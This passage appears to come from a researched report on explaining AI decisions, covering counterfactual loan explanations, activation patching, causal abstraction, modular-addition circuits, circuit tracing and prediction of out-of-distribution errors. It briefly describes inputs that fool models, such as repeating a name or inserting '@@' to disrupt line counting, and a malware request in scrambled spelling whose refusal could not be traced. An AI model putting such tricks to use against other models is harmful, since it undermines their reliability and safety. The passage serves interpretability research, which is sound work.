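After watching the incorrect alcohol app make 16 decisions, with explanations, people predicted its behaviour worse than chance. In 58 per cent of cases, they predicted the answer a correct app would have given. They seem to have relied on what they already knew about alcohol, and they were more confident than people who predicted the chemical app. The same knowledge probably accounts for much of people's success with the correct alcohol app. If so, tests on familiar subjects can make explanations look more informative than they are.

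When people made their own decisions with the correct app, they agreed with it more often after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones, but only when it was safe to go ahead. In the dangerous cases, causal explanations worked better. Celar and Byrne point out that the better explanation in each case was the one that mentioned the danger, which suggests that mentioning the danger mattered more than the type of explanation.

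These experiments mainly compare two ways of wording the same information, since both explanations of Elliot's result cite his full stomach. The counterfactuals were also vaguer than Wachter's. People read that someone would have been over the limit if she had drunk "more units", but not how many more. Celar and Byrne chose cases close to the limit. To judge these, people need to know how many drinks a meal offsets, not just that food lowers the alcohol level and extra drinks raise it. The app's formula would have shown them this, but nobody received it, so the experiments did not test a mechanistic explanation.

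They also did not include a group without explanations. In a later review, Byrne reports that counterfactual explanations help people predict an AI system's decisions better than no explanation does, and that causal explanations help just as much.

Byrne also describes experiments on persuasion. Participants chose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 people: saving 200 for certain, or taking a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. An AI system then recommended the option they had rejected. Without an explanation, a fifth to a quarter of those who had made the usual choice switched. When the system added that results in earlier cases would have been worse with the option they had chosen, between a third and nearly a half switched. A matching causal explanation did not seem to have this effect. A counterfactual explanation can therefore change what people do even when it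 doesn't help them understand how the system works. If a lender's customers liked or followed an explanation, that would not show that they understood it.

### When the lender changes the model

Wachter and colleagues propose counterfactual explanations as advice about future decisions "based on the current decision-making model". A customer may need months or years to follow the advice, and the lender may have retrained or replaced its model by then.

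Suppose the lender in our example retrains its model while the applicant is working to raise her income. The new model subtracts 2 points for every £1,000 of debt instead of 1.5, and is exactly as accurate on past loans as the old one. She comes back with an income of £45,000 and everything else unchanged. She gets 45 − 20 + 10 = 35 points, and the lender refuses her. Of the four changes in the earlier table, only paying off all her debts would still get her the loan.

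Two equally accurate models can differ more than this. If two models are each right about 900 of 1,000 past applicants but wrong about different people, they disagree about 200 applicants. If the lender switched from one model to the other, its accuracy figures would stay the same, but those 200 applicants would get different decisions.

Searching for the smallest change makes the problem worse. In our example, every counterfactual leaves the applicant with exactly 40 points, so she would be refused under any new rule that is even slightly stricter for her. Advice that includes a margin is safer. An income of £50,000 would satisfy both the old model and the new one, but the lender would be asking her to earn £5,000 more than the old model required.

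*REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) describes a tool that can handle questions about several models together. The paper compares it with 16 other tools, including Wachter's method, and lists none of the others as able to explain decisions over time or across several models. A lender could use a tool like this to look for advice that works under both its present model and a planned replacement, but only once the replacement has been trained. The tool reasons about decision trees, models made of branching yes-or-no questions, so a lender with a neural network would first have to approximate the network with a tree.

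Advice can also become outdated partly because people act on it. If many customers learn that the lender counts their debts, some may move those debts to a relative for a month before applying. Reported debts would then be a weaker predictor of repayment, and the lender would have a reason to change its rule. Wachter and colleagues mention fear of such manipulation as one reason firms keep their algorithms secret.

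The lender could protect the applicant by promising to honour its advice for a year. She could then rely on the advice even if the model changed, although the promise would not make the explanation any more informative about the new model.

### One applicant and the whole system

The promise would work because the applicant mostly needs to know about her own case, and an explanation can cover that without describing the model in general. If the bank has recorded her income as £30,000 when she earns £45,000, one counterfactual is enough to show her that the bank refused the loan because of the mistake.

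A regulator who wants to know whether the system discriminates needs much more. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race as well as their exam score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only the exam score. A white student who saw only his own explanation could easily conclude, wrongly, that the network ignored race. Wachter and colleagues warn against this inference and say that large-scale statistical analysis is probably a better way to find bias than explanations of individual decisions.

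Sometimes a few explanations do reveal the whole system. Our applicant learned that she could have got the loan with £15,000 more income, £10,000 less debt or three more years in her job. If she knows that the lender adds up points in fixed proportions, she can work out that £1,000 of debt counts 1.5 times as much as £1,000 of income, and that a year in the job counts five times as much as £1,000 of income. She can then use these weights and her own details to predict the lender's decision about anyone.

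But she has to know already that the proportions are fixed. In a neural network, a debt of £10,000 might count heavily against someone on a low income and hardly at all against someone on a high one. The network could produce the same three explanations for our applicant as a model with fixed proportions, yet lead to quite different decisions for other people. To find out which kind of model the lender has, she would need explanations for many other applicants, or someone would have to examine the model itself.

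## How researchers find mechanisms inside neural networks

Researchers who have a network's weights can change a number inside it partway through a calculation and see how this affects the output. Much of what they know about mechanisms in language models comes from such experiments. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used them in *Interpretability in the Wild* to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by today's standards, completes a sentence that starts "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", because John is the one giving the drink.

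The model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a higher score means a more probable token. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's score from the right one's. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the average difference was 3.56, and the right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". Anything that raises both scores equally, such as a cue that the next word is somebody's name, cancels out.

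### Copying one activation

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that carry information from one word's position in the text to another's. To find out whether a particular head helps the model choose "Mary", researchers use activation patching, which *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, describes as two prompts and three runs:

1. Run the original sentence and record the difference between the scores of "Mary" and "John".
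2. Run an altered sentence, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to". Record the difference between the same two scores, and save the activations.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the chosen head's output with the one saved from the altered sentence. Let the rest of the network continue from there, and record the difference once more.

The effect of the patch is then

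effect = (original difference − patched difference) ÷ (original difference − altered difference)

Suppose the original difference is 3.6, the altered one is 0.1 and the patched one is 2.9. Replacing this one head lowers the difference by 0.7, while altering the whole sentence lowers it by 3.5, so the effect is 0.7 ÷ 3.5, or 0.2. An effect of 0 would mean that the replacement changed nothing. The effect can also be negative, because a few heads push the model towards the wrong name.

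Researchers can also run the model on the altered sentence and insert one activation from the original run. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends this reverse method for finding components that can change the result alone, and the method in the numbered steps for finding components that must stay intact. The two methods can give different results. If either of two heads is enough to produce the original result, replacing one of them in the original run has no effect, but restoring one in the altered run has a large effect.

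### The circuit for Mary and John

Wang and colleagues mostly used a refinement called path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the network. This let them distinguish heads that affect the scores directly from heads that act through other heads. They worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" has appeared before. Others, called S-Inhibition heads, carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the Name Mover heads attend less to "John". The Name Movers then copy the name they attend to most, "Mary".

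To test the circuit, the researchers neutralised every head outside it by replacing the head's output with its average over altered sentences. With only the circuit's 26 heads and the components that process each word separately still working, the network produced 87 per cent of the original score difference.

Surprisingly, when Wang and colleagues neutralised the Name Movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The circuit includes eight of these backups, but it is still incomplete. To test it, they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, and compared the results. The two behaved alike when the heads were chosen at random, but a search for the worst combinations found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's normal score difference. So the circuit is a good guide to how the intact model handles sentences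 of this kind, but sometimes a poor guide to how the model behaves when heads are removed.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to fool the model. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, then mentioning Mary twice should cause more errors. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. They admit that someone could have found this trick without knowing the circuit.

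### A mechanism made of contrasts

Every patching experiment has a fact and a foil. Wang and colleagues tested which head was responsible for the model favouring "Mary" more strongly after one sentence than after another. Their account of the circuit explains a capacity, but they assembled it from many such contrastive experiments, and other contrasts could have produced a different account.

Comparing two sentences does not reveal how the network handles what they have in common. Every original sentence repeats one name, so the heads that detect repetition would have detected it in all of them. Comparing the originals only with one another would have made those heads hard to find. The researchers therefore used three different names in the altered sentences. These sentences still have the same grammar as the originals, so the comparison would not reveal a head that only recognises that a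 name should come next.

A single experiment can be misleading, because the same heads can look vital or useless depending on the foil. Wang and colleagues took the heads that detect repetition and replaced their outputs with outputs from sentences where the repeated name had first appeared in a different position. This did at least 88 per cent as much damage as replacing the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads. When they instead used sentences with a different repeated name in the same position, it did less than 8 per cent as much. So these heads pass on where the repeated name is rather than which name it is.

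Another gap comes from changing one component at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out how large it can be in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* Suppose the score is a cubic polynomial in the outputs of two heads, and one head's output depends linearly on the other's. The polynomial has ten coefficients, but patching one head at a time gives only enough information to determine seven. With five heads, there are 56 coefficients, and patching can determine only 16.

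This matters for predicting what happens when part of the circuit changes. If replacing a Name Mover's output lowers the score difference by 0.5, the same replacement may have a different effect after an S-Inhibition head has changed. Kadu and colleagues tested this by changing an S-Inhibition head, then measuring the score once with the Name Mover's output replaced and once with it held at its original value. In the median run, the Name Mover's effect changed by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size, and a repeat on 24 new prompts also met the limits they had set in advance. They call the result exploratory. It is encouraging for this connection, but the other connections in the circuit would need separate tests.

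### Testing a simpler algorithm

Researchers can know which components matter without knowing what they compute. Causal abstraction is a way to test whether a simple algorithm describes what a complicated network does. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the general theory, and the main experiment is the interchange intervention.

If a network adds three numbers, we might guess that it adds the first two, stores the subtotal in a certain group of neurons, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, it answers 6, and given 4, 5 and 9, it answers 18. We then run 1, 2 and 3 again, but replace those neurons' activations with the ones from the 4, 5 and 9 run. If our guess is right, the subtotal becomes 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should answer 9 + 3 = 12. If those neurons store the sum of the last two numbers instead, it should answer 1 + 14 = 15. If they play no part in the addition, it should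 still answer 6.

This test is more demanding than activation patching because the algorithm has to predict the new answer, 12, which is not the right answer to either of the original sums. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the proportion of swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. A network may spread a subtotal over many neurons that also serve other functions, so researchers often swap a particular combination of activations instead of whole neurons.

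The result still depends on which pairs of inputs the researchers try. An algorithm could pass every swap between small numbers and fail on large ones.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Researchers know most about the mechanisms of very small networks. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a single-layer network to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. Each number ranges from 0 to 112, so there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30 per cent of these. At first it memorised the training questions and did badly on the rest, but after about 10,000 rounds of training it could answer nearly all of the rest too.

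Nanda and colleagues found that the network treats addition as rotation. If a clock has 113 marks, moving the hand by 100 marks and then by 50 leaves it at mark 37. The network does this with sines and cosines:

1. It turns the numbers a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called the frequency.
2. It combines them, using the identities
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
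   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, it computes
   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. It does this for five frequencies and adds up the results. The answer with the highest total wins.

The table works this out for 100 + 50, comparing the right answer with a wrong one and counting all five frequencies equally:

| Frequency k | Score of 37 (right) | Score of 45 (wrong) |
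|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone can barely tell the two answers apart, but the others can.

We can prove that this algorithm always works. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Here the angle is k(a + b − c)/113 turns. Because 113 is prime and k is less than 113, this is a whole number only if a + b − c is a multiple of 113, which means c is the right answer. The right answer therefore always scores 5, and every wrong answer scores less. The real network gives the frequencies unequal weights, but the argument still holds if all the weights are positive.

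This covers all 12,769 questions at once, which a record of past answers cannot do, because even 12,768 correct answers would not prove that the last one will be correct.

But the proof is about the algorithm, so it applies to the network only if the network follows the algorithm closely enough. There is strong evidence that it does. The formula accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies makes the network no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improves its performance. The unexplained 5 per cent could still cause a mistake. We can check this network by running all 12,769 questions, but a language model has too many possible prompts to test them all.

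Nanda and colleagues also used the mechanism to track how the network changed during training. Measures of how well the five frequencies were working improved steadily before accuracy on the unseen questions suddenly rose. Tests of the answers alone would have shown little sign of the coming change. However, Nanda and colleagues knew which frequencies to track because they had already studied the finished network.

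### Clocks and pizzas

Other researchers have since found the same structure in other networks. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated the result for 113 numbers, and *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which networks that add this way arrange the numbers in a circle. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometry in a network that generates images of the answers.

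The mechanism did not carry over as well to other tasks. *A Toy Model of Universality* proposed a general version that would also explain how networks combine two reorderings of a list. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers trained networks on that task under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

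There were also signs that networks could add in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) named the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues had described "Clock", and reported a second one called "Pizza". The Pizza algorithm averages the two numbers' positions on the circle to get the point halfway between them. The direction of this point from the centre gives the sum, without any multiplication. But if the two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the halfway point is close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. A Pizza network should therefore respond more strongly when the numbers are close together on the circle. This side effect could reveal the mechanism, like the time that Cummins's calculating machines take to multiply.

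In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) looked for this side effect in a Clock network and a Pizza network downloaded from the earlier study, and found it in both. The first layer's neurons in both networks arranged the pairs of numbers in almost the same flat disc, which is what averaging would produce. They concluded that the Clock algorithm is possible in theory but does not occur naturally. Their experiments used addition modulo 59 instead of 113.

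McCracken and colleagues argue that all these networks share a single, more abstract algorithm. On their account, each frequency narrows down the possible answers, and the network picks the answer that best fits all the frequencies. Remainders can narrow down a number in a similar way. For example, the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Clock and Pizza would be two ways of carrying out the shared algorithm.

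The dispute hardly affects predictions about the network's answers, because every account implies that the network will add correctly. It matters more for predicting the effects of altering the network, because the accounts differ on what the neurons do.

### Tracing one output on one prompt

Large language models are much harder to explain than a network that only adds. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses attribution graphs for a narrower task, tracing the steps by which a model produced one output from one prompt. Each graph explains an event, although it covers many contrasts instead of one.

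The method uses the stand-in network of features that helped explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add corrections wherever the stand-in's activations differ from the original model's. They also copy the original's attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between each pair of words. The stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original. They measure one feature's direct influence on another by multiplying the first feature's activation by the weight of the connection between them. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so they delete the weak ones and group similar features by hand.

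Lindsey and colleagues used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A shortcut also leads directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento". This test is much like an interchange intervention and provides good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

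Lindsey and colleagues describe such cases as "existence proofs", meaning that the mechanism operates in this context but may not in others. To generalise, researchers would first have to find the same steps with many other prompts. This is difficult because features are often narrower than the concepts people use to label them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active for all twelve.

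A more direct approach is to study those connections between features that stay the same for every prompt. Most of these are hard to interpret, because many features that are never active together still have strong connections. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they looked only at features that are active during two-digit addition. Some features respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and these promote answers ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the answer. This account covers many sums, but it describes a collection of shortcuts and has no equivalent of the proof for the network that adds modulo 113.

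The method also copies the attention patterns without explaining them. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer back to the text after option B. It did not show how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, because that happened in the attention patterns. A graph like this is little help in predicting how the model will answer the next question.

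Inactive features can matter too. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer, and these switch off when the model recognises a name. Researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. The researchers might have missed these features without this comparison, even though an attribution graph does not need a foil.

Finally, researchers have to test the predictions on the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graphs and the actual effect of removing the first feature. The predictions were fairly good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later. The method can also fail completely on unusual text. When the model refused a request for malicious software written with scrambled spelling and capitals, the graph for the scrambled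 words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so nobody could trace the source of the refusal. The scrambled text was a new kind of input for the stand-in network, and safety researchers would want to understand how models handle such input.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that anyone can use to produce attribution graphs for several popular models with public weights.

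### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that this field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes that the field's explanations have four properties. They are about the model itself (model-level), refer to things that exist inside it (ontic), trace causes step by step (causal-mechanistic), and can be disproved by evidence (falsifiable).

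By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition, saying that a lender would have approved a loan for someone with a higher income is not a mechanistic explanation, because it skips the steps between the income and the decision. An attribution graph can qualify even though it explains a single event, so a mechanistic explanation need not explain a capacity.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it gives the same outputs as the model. The 87 per cent figure for the Mary and John circuit measures this kind. An explanation has explanatory faithfulness if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations. A calculator that multiplies by repeated addition is a behaviourally faithful explanation of one that uses the school method, because both give the same products, but it lacks explanatory faithfulness because their steps differ.

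Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every network contains a single ideal explanation of its behaviour, which researchers are trying to extract. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is only one right way to divide a network into parts. They would choose the division that best helps with the task at hand, whether that is controlling the model's outputs or detecting deception. Biologists similarly study organs, cells and molecules without treating any one level as the true one.

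The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because an account in terms of frequencies and one in terms of neurons can both be true of the same adding network. If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the Clock algorithm fails by either standard, since its steps do not match the network's activations and it would wrongly predict the effects of changing them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also point out that the whole project depends on the assumption that people can understand the algorithms networks learn. The adding network supports this assumption, but that network performs only one simple task.

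### Is it enough to explain single decisions?

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that no number of explanations of single decisions will provide the understanding that safety requires. They accept that such explanations are useful, for instance to someone who wants to know how to get a different decision. But these explanations do not show how the system works as a whole, so we cannot use them to predict what it will do in untested situations.

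Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a "phone" label on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. The label could explain this one decision, but not why it affected the result more than the fruit did. Researchers who looked inside CLIP found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Kästner and Crook say that this finding made it easy to predict what CLIP would do with other labels. They ask us to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner.

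Researchers studying InceptionV1, a network that classifies images, traced how its early layers use more than 50,000 weights to detect curves. One of them then set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same design, and the new network responded to images in much the same way. This is strong evidence that they understood the curve detector, because an incorrect account would probably have produced a network that behaved differently. However, the evidence covers only curve detection, which is a small part of classifying images.

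There are good reasons to doubt Kästner and Crook's conclusion. Photographing the apple with and without its label is enough to reveal the weakness, and anyone who saw the result would probably try other labels, even without knowing about the neurons. Williams and colleagues reject the sharp division between studying behaviour and studying mechanisms. They point out that careful experiments on unusual inputs and on a model's failures are among the best sources of ideas about how it works.

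A critic could also say that safety decisions cannot wait for a complete account of a large model, and that an incomplete account may create false confidence. Wang and colleagues' circuit explained most of the model's behaviour on a simple task but failed some tests badly. Doctors who prescribed drugs for extra heartbeats understood part of a mechanism, and many of their patients died.

Kästner and Crook make a stronger argument when they say that nobody can test every input. A long list of explained decisions does little to help us predict the next one unless we know what the decisions have in common, which we can learn from a mechanism. Experiments are needed to find out whether we learn this better from a mechanism than from careful testing, and the CLIP example does not settle it.

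## Experiments that predict behaviour on new inputs from a model's internals

An account of a model's internals can fit everything researchers have observed and still be wrong. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that translates English into Spanish, where a doctor has to be "el doctor" or "la doctora". Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and researchers find a neuron that makes the program choose the masculine form. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the program biased, or it might respond to men. Either way, suppressing it would have the same effect on the training sentences. To find out which it is, researchers have to predict how the neuron will respond to a sentence about a woman doctor, and then check.

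Lee and colleagues regard prediction as the strongest test of an interpretation. They also want claims that evidence could refute and findings that hold up when researchers repeat the work or vary the data. None of the four families of methods they rated met all three standards.

### Checking that a known mechanism is running

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested whether knowing a mechanism helps to predict when a model will make mistakes. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, and five tasks:

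- picking the name that appears only once in a sentence, as in the Mary and John task
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country that a city is in
- answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects
- obeying an instruction to pretend not to know the Harry Potter books, when asked which book a passage comes from

Earlier researchers had worked out the mechanisms for names and prices, but only parts of the mechanisms for the other three tasks.

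Huang and colleagues made two new versions of each task, for ten out-of-distribution settings in total. Each version changed something that should not affect the answer. For example, they replaced American names with those of ancient Chinese poets, changed the currency symbol, or added a fifth option that read "The correct answer is A". They chose changes that made the model less accurate, then tried to tell which of its answers were right without knowing the right answers.

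Their best method was counterfactual simulation. For the names task, it works like this:

1. Use interchange interventions, which swap activations between runs, to find where the model stores whether the answer is the first name or the second. Do this with familiar sentences.
2. Run the model on a new sentence, such as one in which Du Fu and Su Shi are working at a school and Su Shi gives somebody a book. Suppose the model answers "Du Fu", the first name. Save the activations from the place found in step 1.
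3. Insert them into a run on a familiar sentence that the model gets right. In this one, Emma and Tom are working at a school and Emma gives somebody a book, so the model would normally answer "Tom", the second name.
4. See whether the model now answers "Emma", the first name. Repeat with other familiar sentences and average the results.

If the model switches to the first name each time, its usual mechanism probably produced "Du Fu", and that answer is probably right. If it does not switch, the model must have reached "Du Fu" some other way, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. The method would miss mistakes where the mechanism ran normally but stored the wrong position.

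Extrapolating from a mechanism usually requires assuming that it also operates in the new case. Counterfactual simulation tests that assumption for every new input, whereas researchers comparing how rats and humans process aflatoxin had to study each stage separately.

### How well it worked

Huang and colleagues measured success by AUC-ROC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose a method scores three right answers 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three wrong ones 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and the right answer scores higher in eight, so the AUC-ROC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect method would give 1.

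They compared counterfactual simulation with two older approaches. One uses the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. The other uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's activations, usually without knowing whether the model uses those activations. The table gives one new version of each task:

| Task | What changed | Model's accuracy | Best older method | Counterfactual simulation |
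|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Prices | Currency symbol | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Cities | Language of the prompt's labels | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.939 |
| Multiple choice | Misleading fifth option | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter | Wording of the prompt | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation had the highest AUC-ROC in eight of the ten new versions, and it improved on the older methods by 13.84 per cent on average. Its gain was more than 0.2 on names and prices, but 0.04 or less on the tasks whose mechanisms researchers only partly understood. The Harry Potter result varied by 0.056 between repeats, so that small gain could be due to chance. On familiar multiple-choice questions, the model's own confidence did slightly better than counterfactual simulation. Huang and colleagues think this is because questions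 about law and algebra have little in common except their format, so the known mechanism covers little of what the model does.

The older methods often did well on familiar inputs but worse on less familiar ones. In one version of the cities task, the prompt gave two example cities from a single country before asking about a city elsewhere. With Vietnamese examples, the model was right 89 per cent of the time and its confidence had an AUC-ROC of 0.90. With Surinamese examples, those figures fell to 72 per cent and 0.69. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.93 in both cases.

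Counterfactual simulation also runs the model many more times than the other methods, which might account for some of its advantage. A fairer comparison is between two probes of the same kind, one at the end of the prompt, where researchers often put probes, and one where the mechanism stores its key variable. On the price and city tasks, the two probes did equally well on familiar inputs. On all four new versions of these tasks, the probe at the mechanism's location did better, by 0.02 to 0.10. This is good evidence that knowing the mechanism helps, even without the extra runs.

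But some activations that strongly affect the answer are poor predictors of whether it is right. Huang and colleagues found examples in the model's early layers, and suggest that the model computes these activations correctly whether or not it goes on to make a mistake. Similarly, someone who copies down 27 and 32 correctly may still multiply them incorrectly.

Counterfactual simulation can also only be run once the model has answered, so it can flag a likely mistake but cannot predict what that answer will be. Every change in the experiment left the correct method for the task the same, so the results don't cover inputs that need a different method.

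### Misleading a model that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) used a mechanism to find an input that would mislead a model before they had seen it fail. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to end a line in text of a fixed width. This is hard because the model receives tokens, which don't directly show how long a line is. In one prompt, lines can be up to 50 characters long, the last line has 42 so far, and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and eight letters would make 51, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit, since it would bring the line to only 46 characters.

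Researchers found activations that represent the number of characters in the current line and others that represent the maximum line length. Attention heads compare the two to estimate how much room is left, and the model compares that estimate with the length of the next word. When they replaced the activations for 42 characters with those for other counts, the researchers could change whether the model started a new line.

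Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues found that in records of changes to computer code, these heads sometimes attend instead to "@@", which programmers' tools use as a divider. This suggested that "@@" might disrupt the count in ordinary prose. The researchers tested this on the aluminium prompt, where the model had given the line break a probability of 0.79. When they inserted "@@" without changing the length of the line, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break properly.

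They also tried 180 different pairs of characters, because any meaningless insertion might have had the same effect. Most pairs lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and it usually remained the most likely next token. A few lowered it much more, and most of those were symbols used in code or as dividers. Pairs that drew more of the heads' attention tended to lower the probability more. The mechanism therefore helped predict one failure and explain which other insertions would cause it.

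Someone who knew nothing about the heads could have found the weakness by testing the same 180 pairs, but they would first have needed a reason to insert symbols from code into prose. The researchers had that reason because they had observed the heads on code as well as prose. If they had studied only prose, they could have described the counting mechanism accurately without learning that "@@" interferes with it.

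### Two rules that agree on familiar strings

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied models that behave alike on familiar inputs but differently on new ones. They trained 270 small models to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training data:

- **Equal count:** a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
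- **Nested:** a string is true if it also never has more closing brackets than opening ones at any point, reading from left to right.

The rules disagree about the string)(():

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | ( | ) | ) | ( | ( | ) |
| Opening minus closing so far | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The running total ends at 0, so the string is true by the equal-count rule. But the total falls to −1 at the third bracket, which has no open bracket to close, so the string is false by the nested rule.

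Every string in the training data either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, like `(())`, or met neither condition, like `)`. All the models learned to label familiar strings with at least 99 per cent accuracy. Li and colleagues then gave them 1,000 strings of a kind missing from the training data, with equal numbers of each bracket but not properly nested.

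The models' near-perfect accuracy on familiar strings did not predict how they would label new ones. Sixty-six models labelled every new string true, as the equal-count rule requires. Twenty-eight came close to the nested rule, labelling at least 90 per cent of the new strings false, but only three followed it perfectly. Another 18, all with a single layer, followed an unintended rule, labelling a new string true if its first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. This rule mislabels half of the familiar false strings, so the finished models could not have been using it on familiar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the models picked up the rule early in training, then learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones.

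To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at its attention heads as it processed familiar strings. They called a position a violation if there were more closing than opening brackets up to that point, as at the third position in the table. At the end of a string, some models have heads that consistently give violations more attention than other positions, or consistently give them less. They called a head hierarchical if it separated violations from other positions in at least 80 per cent of the strings that contained both.

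Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nested rule on more than half of the new strings. However, about a third of the models that followed the rule this often had no such head. Lee and colleagues judged that attention patterns failed all three of their standards, including prediction, but the patterns were quite informative in this experiment.

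Li and colleagues also tested their predictions on models they had set aside. The presence of a hierarchical head predicted the rule with an AUC-ROC of 0.85, while training settings, such as the number of layers, scored 0.95. But when the researchers set aside every model with a particular combination of settings, the settings scored 0.54, barely better than chance, and the heads still scored 0.73. The settings were the better predictor only when other models had been trained the same way.

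### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues did a similar experiment with 79 models that turn English statements into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the right answer, and so did moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules produce different questions from "My dog who doesn't sing does dance." Moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?", while moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

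The researchers looked for attention heads that attend strongly to the main auxiliary just before the model writes its question. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76 per cent mostly moved the main auxiliary in new sentences, and 85 per cent of all models that did so had one. Even so, the heads improve prediction only slightly. The figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models mostly moved the main auxiliary, so always predicting this would be right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 72 per cent for predictions based on the heads.

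### Heads that work against the rule they predict

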